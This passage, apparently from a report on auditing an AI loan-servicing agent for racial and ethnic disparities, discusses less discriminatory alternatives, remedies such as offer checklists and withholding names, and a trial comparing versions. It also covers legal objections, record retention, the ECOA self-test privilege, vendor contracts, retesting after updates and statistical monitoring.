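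That change could have a large effect on what lenders do. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team, but their methods of searching for alternatives varied widely. Examinations had been the main reason lenders did this work. A servicer's remaining reasons to do it include state law, the Fair Housing Act and the risk of disparate-treatment claims.

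### Why a gain can vanish on new data

An alternative that looks good on existing records is easy to find. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless to a lender. They conclude that an alternative should count only if it can reasonably be expected to perform well on people it hasn't seen.

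Accuracy rarely makes a disparity inevitable, though some lenders claim it does. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 700 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, leaving a gap of ten percentage points in approval rates. Rejecting 100 good applicants from the first group would close the gap, and the model would still approve 1,200 of the 1,300 good applicants and nobody who would default. Accuracy therefore forces a lender to accept a gap only if its model is already more accurate than that, and few real credit models come close. The example shows that better rules exist in principle, but not that anyone can find them, because it assumes knowledge of who will repay.

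Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best alternative can take an impractical amount of computation, but they also show that a lender with full information about the applicants could efficiently get very close to it. A lender could still defend itself by saying that it missed a slightly better model, but not a much better one.

In one experiment, researchers retrained models on random samples of the data, chose the one with the smallest disparity out of 100, and tested it on new people. On a large income dataset, the disparity fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 points, and one type of model also predicted better. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the search produced no significant reduction. The chosen model had the smallest disparity on new data about 1% of the time, the same as picking one of the 100 at random.

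Gillis and colleagues had similar trouble with the German data. One alternative appeared to reduce the gap by 12.3 points but reduced it by only 2.2 points on new data. The alternative also approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original model, so it no longer met the lender's business need. The search had used records of only about 200 people. Across all 18 audits, the gap still shrank on new data in 15 and widened in three.

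When a servicer compares several versions of its agent, the smallest measured gap usually understates that version's true gap. Suppose the servicer tests ten versions, each with a true gap of 2 points, and measures each gap with a standard error of 1.1 points. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 0.3 points, even though no version is better than the others. The servicer should therefore choose a version using one set of files and measure that version's gap again on a separate set.

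For the same reason, a version the servicer rejected may later turn out to have been fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this, because even an honest search will sometimes miss the best option. A servicer is in a better position if it can show what it knew when it made the choice.

### Remedies for a servicing agent

A servicer usually can't retrain a language model hundreds of times, but it can change what the model reads, what it is allowed to decide and what happens to its drafts. Very little published evidence shows how well these changes work in servicing, so the servicer needs to test each one on its own files.

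**Withholding names and addresses.** Software replaces the borrower's name and street address with placeholders before the agent drafts a message, then restores them before sending. This takes little work, although the agent still needs to know the borrower's state to include the right legal notices. It prevents the agent from reacting to the name and address if the software catches every copy, including the name in an email address. It can't remove cues in the borrower's own words, because the agent has to read a message like Vega's "I can no pay all this month" to answer it. A separate program could give the agent a neutral summary instead, but that program might misread her English, and the agent would then rely on the mistake.

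One alternative is a required checklist of offers, in which ordinary code works out which offers each borrower qualifies for and blocks any message that omits one. The agent still writes the text but no longer decides whether the borrower hears about the hardship plan. The servicer has to build and maintain the code, and more borrowers may take extensions they could have managed without, which cost them interest. The code will also apply a bad rule every time. If it lists the plan only for people with online accounts, every message will pass the check, but older borrowers without accounts will still not hear about the plan. Even when the plan is included, the agent could put it in the first line for some borrowers and the last line for others.

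If the agent uses fixed templates and everyone who is 38 days late gets the same text, the messages can't differ by race. Differences can return if the agent chooses among templates, or if the Spanish version leaves something out. Templates also can't respond to what a borrower has written, so people with unusual problems may give up.

A servicer can revise the agent's instructions in minutes, but the results are unpredictable. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, telling models to be fair narrowed some gaps and widened others. Deleting an instruction that tests have linked to the gap, such as "prioritize reliable payers", is more promising because it removes a known cause. The servicer has to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

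**Switching to another model** most resembles the search in credit scoring. The four models in the mortgage audit had very different gaps on the same applications, so switching can change the gap. But the servicer may have to negotiate a new contract and recheck accuracy, legal notices and every other outcome, including the reasons the agent records.

Karvonen and Marks recommend changing the model's internals over relying on prompts alone. Their evidence is encouraging, but it comes from decisions about job applicants. A correction built to remove differences in how the model treats Black and white people might not cover Hispanic names or a borrower's dialect. Most servicers would also need their vendor to make the change.

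Employees who review the agent's messages can correct factual errors and handle cases it misunderstands. But reading every message is slow, and reviewers who see one message at a time are no better able than an automated check to notice a gap between groups. They may also be biased, as the mortgage loan officers were. Review works better if employees check drafts against the list of offers without seeing the borrower's name.

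### Choosing between versions

Before testing anything, the servicer has to define its business need and decide how much performance it would give up. Suppose it defines the need as getting borrowers up to date within 90 days. Last year it kept a cheaper model even though the share of borrowers who caught up fell by two percentage points, so it sets two points as the largest acceptable loss. It records the need and the limit in the dated document, along with the disparity to measure and the rule for choosing among the alternatives.

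Old files can show what each version would write, but not how borrowers would respond, because their payments followed the messages they received. Comparing repayment requires a live trial. In this invented example, the servicer sets aside 20,000 newly late accounts that played no part in designing the versions. Half belong to Black borrowers and half to white borrowers, and the auditor again knows each borrower's race. The servicer randomly assigns 5,000 accounts to each version, with equal numbers from both groups. The brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

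| Version | Borrowers who caught up | Change from current agent, in points | Gap in hearing about the plan, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 41.0% | None | 6.0 (3.8 to 8.2) |
| Names withheld | 40.9% | −0.1 (−1.7 to 1.5) | 2.1 (−0.1 to 4.3) |
| Checklist | 41.2% | +0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) |
| Templates only | 38.5% | −2.5 (−4.1 to −0.9) | 0.0, because every message names the plan |

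The templates have the smallest gap, but they probably reduce repayment by more than the servicer said it could accept. For the other two new versions, the whole interval for repayment is better than a two-point loss, so both meet the business need. The checklist is the better of the two because its gap is very unlikely to exceed one point, while the gap with names withheld could be more than four. Comparing the upper ends of the intervals for the gap also gives some protection against picking a version whose gap looked small by chance.

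The result shows why the servicer needs to allow for uncertainty. If it required equal measured performance, it would accept the checklist but reject withholding names over a loss of 0.1 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance in the trial.

Even with the checklist, the agent still reads "Vega" and could write to her more coldly, so the auditor should repeat the name-swap test on tone, threats and follow-up messages. The servicer could also use the checklist and withhold names, but it would have to test the combination because the trial didn't include it. Under Relman Colfax's conditions, the servicer should check that Hispanic and older borrowers haven't become worse off.

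In this trial, a quarter of the borrowers receive messages from an agent with a known gap. That is hard to justify if a name-swap test has already shown that the agent reacts to names. The servicer could instead drop the current agent from the trial and compare the new versions with the previous quarter's repayment rate. This comparison would be less reliable because repayment also changes with the season and the economy.

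Estimating race creates another difficulty, because a remedy can change how much of the true gap the estimate captures. In the earlier two-cell example where the agent reacts to both kinds of cue, the true gap is 8 points and the weighted estimate is 4.8. If the servicer withholds names and addresses, only the reaction to dialect remains. The true gap falls to 5 points and the weighted estimate falls to 1.8, so the remedy appears to remove more than 60% of the gap when it has removed less than 40%. An auditor who has to estimate race should also check each version with dialect tests.

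### The objection that the choice is itself discriminatory

A critic could say that the servicer used race to make a decision, because it sorted results by race and picked the version that was better for Black borrowers. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is arguably closer to this situation. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

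Black and colleagues (2024) answer the argument from the Harvard case. That decision rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which doesn't directly bind private companies, and it concerned colleges that counted race when deciding on individual applicants. A developer who compares models by their racial results makes no decision about any individual based on race. *Ricci* is also consistent with this practice. New Haven discarded the exam results of identifiable people who had already taken it, and the Court said that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to everyone. A servicer that chooses a version before sending any messages is in a position similar to that employer's.

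This reply is persuasive for the checklist, which applies the same rule to every borrower, because race affects only the choice of system. It doesn't cover ways of closing a gap that also make the system treat a particular person differently because of race. Adding race to a risk score, the correction that Coots and colleagues tested, means scoring two otherwise identical people differently. Giving the agent each borrower's estimated race would have the same flaw.

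Some remedies fall in between. Suppose the servicer told the agent always to mention the plan to borrowers in certain ZIP codes because many Black borrowers live there. The instruction never mentions race, but the servicer would be using location as a proxy for it to give one group an advantage. The CFPB's 2026 comment on proxies covers that situation. Black and colleagues also accept that training a model to approve groups at equal rates may raise legal concerns.

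Upstart adopted a measure of this kind before the monitorship began. Its model grouped colleges by their graduates' average income, and Upstart adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest. A college's racial makeup could therefore affect its graduates' scores, whatever their own race. A court might consider that a fair correction or a racial classification, so a servicer would do better to use a remedy that treats everyone alike.

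An alternative is also easier to defend if it leaves no group worse off. In the trial, the current agent told 68% of white borrowers and 62% of Black borrowers about the plan, while the checklist version told about 99% of both. The servicer could justify choosing the checklist version to a white borrower without mentioning race. A version that closed the gap by telling only 62% of white borrowers would be much harder to defend, and it wouldn't help any Black borrowers keep their cars.

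## Keeping records, correcting harm and testing again

A servicer that switches to a better agent still has to help the borrowers who received the old agent's messages. To find them, it needs records that show what the agent read, wrote and did in each case.

### What to log

| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Rerun the agent that wrote the message |
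| Instructions, templates and offer rules in force that day | Find which part caused a gap |
| Exact text the agent read, including results from its tools | See which facts and cues it had |
| Every draft, with the checking program's verdict | Separate the agent's conduct from later corrections |
| Staff edits | See whether employees narrowed or widened a gap |
| Message sent, with time, channel and language | Code the outcome |
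| Action taken or refused, with any recorded reason | Compare extensions, fee waivers and transfers |

The log needs a saved copy of what the agent read, because borrowers' files change. By June, Marisol Vega's file will contain payments and notes that the agent couldn't have seen in March. For a hosted model, the log should give the exact version, since a label such as "latest" may refer to a different model each month. The log should also include runs that failed or ended in a decision to wait, or the auditor will miss borrowers who heard nothing.

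Creditors with computerized systems don't have to keep a paper copy if they can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner", according to a comment in the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*. Running a language model again doesn't meet this condition, because the new draft may differ from the original and the vendor may have retired the model, so the servicer has to store the original draft.

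### How long to keep it

Regulation B requires creditors to keep consumer credit records for 25 months after they notify someone of a decision on an application or of adverse action on an existing account. This requirement doesn't clearly cover an ordinary late-payment message, because the regulation's definition of adverse action excludes actions a creditor takes on a delinquent account. If a court treated a request for an extension as an application, refusing it would start the 25-month period. A creditor that has notice of an investigation, an enforcement proceeding or a lawsuit must keep its records until the matter ends.

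Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires servicers to keep records for at least three years after each consequential decision, a category that may not include a plain reminder. These records may include version identifiers, change logs and notes on changes that reduce harm. Vendors must keep their own version records and update notices for three years after creating them.

Regulation B's 25-month retention period and Colorado's three-year period are both shorter than the five years borrowers generally have to sue under ECOA. If a servicer refuses an extension on March 1, 2027, and Regulation B applies, its retention period ends on April 1, 2029. Colorado's ends in March 2030, but the borrower can sue until March 2032. A servicer would struggle to defend itself without its logs, so keeping them for at least five years is safer. Few people should have access to the logs because they will contain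 details such as illnesses and family disputes.

### Which tests the law protects

ECOA makes the results of some voluntary tests privileged, so regulators and borrowers generally can't obtain or use them in ECOA matters. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test must be designed and used specifically to check compliance with ECOA, and it must create information that the creditor could not get from its loan files or other credit records. The statute, published by Justia as *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021), covers tests of "any aspect of a credit transaction" and lets an independent third party run them.

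The official comments give the use of fictitious applicants, with or without matched pairs, as an example of a self-test. They exclude statistical analysis of data from existing loan files.

| Work | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Name-swap test on invented files | Privileged |
| Name-swap test on copies of real files | New drafts probably privileged, original files not |
| Survey asking borrowers their race | Answers may be privileged |
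| Comparison of sent messages using BISG | Not privileged |
| Regression on servicing records | Not privileged |

The status of a test on copied files is less certain because the comments don't mention language models. A regulator could argue that the results come from loan files. The servicer could reply that it has to run the agent to learn what it would write to Emily Larson, because Vega's file doesn't contain that information.

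If the servicer also uses the test to check compliance with state law, only the ECOA portion qualifies. Under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, a test of a neutral rule's disparate impact may not qualify at all. A test that a court or agency requires doesn't qualify, because it isn't voluntary.

A self-test that finds nothing wrong is privileged. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the servicer keeps the privilege only by taking appropriate corrective action. It has to identify the likely cause, assess how far the violation extends and carry out a plan that includes a way to show progress. It can't refuse to take corrective action because the test used fictional borrowers. Correcting the problem is not an admission of a violation.

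"More likely than not" is a lower standard than statistical significance. For example, a 1.5-point gap measured on 870 pairs may not be statistically significant but is probably real, so the servicer may still have to act.

The privilege has large gaps. It doesn't apply to a case filed only under state law, such as a disparate-impact claim over an auto loan. In such a case, a court could order the servicer to produce the results, although the servicer could ask for limits on their use. Regulators are always allowed to learn whether and when the servicer ran a test, and its method and scope. Once a court finds an ECOA violation or the servicer admits one, the results can also help determine the penalty.

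A servicer loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to a borrower, an agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself against an ECOA claim. It can share the results with an outside compliance auditor, but it can't advertise a favorable result and keep the rest privileged. It also risks losing the privilege if it keeps running the same agent after an unfavorable result.

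Because of these rules, counsel should record the test's purpose and scope before anyone runs it. The auditor should then run the name-swap test, report it separately from any analysis of real records, and start the correction. The records analysis can follow. The servicer should assume that a regulator may read this analysis, but should still do it, because it needs the results to find the affected borrowers. Attorney-client privilege may protect some of this work.

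### What to do with a finding

The auditor should first repeat the test on fresh files, using the outcome and method in the dated document. This should take days rather than months, because the borrowers are already 30 to 60 days late. If the gap is large, the servicer should restrict the agent while the auditor confirms the result, for example by imposing the checklist of offers or having employees approve every draft. Shutting the agent off with nothing to replace it could leave all 40,000 borrowers without a message.

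The auditor can then use the logs to help establish when the problem began. If the vendor still offers earlier versions of the agent, the auditor can rerun them on the same files and find the first version that shows the gap. Any borrower who received a message from that version or a later affected one may need a remedy.

Suppose the agent told 67% of 8,000 Hispanic borrowers about the plan and 70% of the other 32,000, and the servicer's tests lead it to attribute the whole difference to names. About 240 more Hispanic borrowers should have heard about the plan, but nobody can identify which 240 of the 2,640 who weren't told were left out because of their names. The servicer also shouldn't choose whom to help by estimated ethnicity, so the simplest remedy is to tell all 12,240 borrowers who weren't told.

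A late offer doesn't repair all the harm caused by the delay. If Vega learns about the plan in July instead of March and has paid three $25 late fees that an extension would have prevented, the servicer should refund the $75 and correct any credit reporting that resulted from the delay. Borrowers who have lost their cars need individual review, since an extension is useless to them unless they can get the car back. The servicer should offer extensions rather than apply them automatically, because they add interest.

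The privilege itself requires less than this. A servicer has to compensate only real applicants whom the test identifies as likely victims, and a test with fictional borrowers identifies none. But the other borrowers may still have legal claims and still need to hear about the plan.

Counsel will probably want to leave the test out of the letters. Under the CFPB's comments, a new offer of credit doesn't by itself count as disclosing the test results, but enclosing them with the offer could. Leaving the test out protects the servicer but disadvantages the borrower, since Vega would learn about the plan but not that her name may have delayed the offer. Synchrony avoided a civil penalty partly by reporting itself to a regulator, but a servicer that voluntarily gives an agency its test results gives up the privilege.

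The servicer should record the test results, which explanations the auditor checked, who chose the remedy and why they rejected the alternatives. Regulation B requires the servicer to keep all recorded information about a self-test for 25 months. The period starts once the servicer has the results and has decided what correction, if any, is appropriate.

### When the agent comes from a vendor

Federal guidance on bank models mostly leaves out AI servicing agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin announcing new guidance from three bank regulators, excludes generative and agentic AI. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The bulletin's text doesn't support Barilone's argument that it raises validation requirements for servicers' AI vendors.

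The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the systems it excludes. For these systems, banks could sensibly follow its advice on vendor products, which is to understand how the product works, have someone validate it, monitor its results and document any customization, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A name-swap test is suitable when the code is secret because it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs.

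In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does address agents, under the name "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. It suggests stronger controls where failure would do more harm, and warns that a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps with internal drafting. Drafting isn't always low-risk for a servicer, though, because its agent's drafts go to borrowers. The framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework's suggested practices include reassessing a system after a material change and preparing ways to suspend it and compensate customers.

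The agencies described their 2023 guidance on outside contractors as relevant to all third-party relationships, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have AI questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). None of this guidance directly covers an auto-finance company that isn't a bank, but a bank that hires one may impose similar terms by contract.

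Colorado's law more explicitly divides fault between the servicer and the vendor, according to their conduct, in state discrimination cases over consequential decisions. The vendor is liable only if the servicer used the system as the vendor intended or agreed, and the system materially influenced the decision. Neither company can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. An indemnity from the vendor therefore wouldn't protect the servicer if its instruction to "prioritize reliable payers" caused the harm.

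Vendors must also notify Colorado customers of updates likely to materially affect a system's results. But the law requires notice only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update, so the servicer should negotiate for more. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing the structure of a federal purchasing clause that took effect in October 2026. The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. A servicer would also want the old and new versions available at the same time, complete logs, and a promise to keep test results confidential, since a disclosure by anyone with lawful access can end the privilege.

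### When to test again

| Change | What to test before release |
|---|---|
| New model, version or training | Names, dialects and languages, on the full set of outcomes |
| New instructions or templates | Names and languages, on every message type affected |
| New eligibility or contact rule | The rule's effect on each group in past records |
| New data source or tool | Any cue that it adds to the file |
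| New checking program or translation | Errors and delays in each language |

Each new version has to meet the original equivalence margin. If the servicer compared it only with the previous version, small increases in the gap between groups could accumulate. Five updates that each widened the gap by one point would all pass a test with a three-point margin, but together they would widen it by five points.

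Sometimes a security fix can't wait for a full test. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve advises limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. For a servicing agent, this could mean having employees check every draft for a week.

To detect unannounced changes to a hosted model, the servicer can run the agent every week on the same few hundred invented files. If the share of messages that mention the plan suddenly changes, something in the system has probably changed. This check shows when a full test is needed, but it doesn't measure a gap between groups. The servicer should also repeat the full test at least once a year, because the mix of borrowers and the contents of their files change even if the agent doesn't.

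### False alarms in monthly monitoring

Between tests, the auditor can compare the messages that each group received every month. Suppose the groups are in fact treated alike and each month's check uses the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The true figure is somewhat lower if the same borrowers appear in consecutive months, because the checks are then not independent. It is much higher if the auditor tests all eleven outcomes in the codebook each month.

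The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.25% per month and the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it misses more real gaps. If the real gap is three points and each month's estimate has a standard error of one point, the chance of detecting the gap in a given month falls from 85% at the 5% level to 49% at the 0.25% level.

A better approach is to keep the 5% level and confirm each alarm on a second, separate sample of messages. If there is no gap, both checks will be significant in 0.25% of months, so the chance of a false finding over 20 months is again about 5%. If the second sample is as large as the first, the chance of detecting and confirming the three-point gap is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The auditor needs the extra sample only in months with an alarm.

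Small, lasting gaps need a different check. With the same standard error, a one-point gap would trigger an alarm in only about 17% of months. Combining 12 months of messages reduces the standard error to 0.29 points and raises the chance of detection to 93%. The auditor should set the dates of these combined checks in advance, because testing the growing total every month would increase false alarms again.
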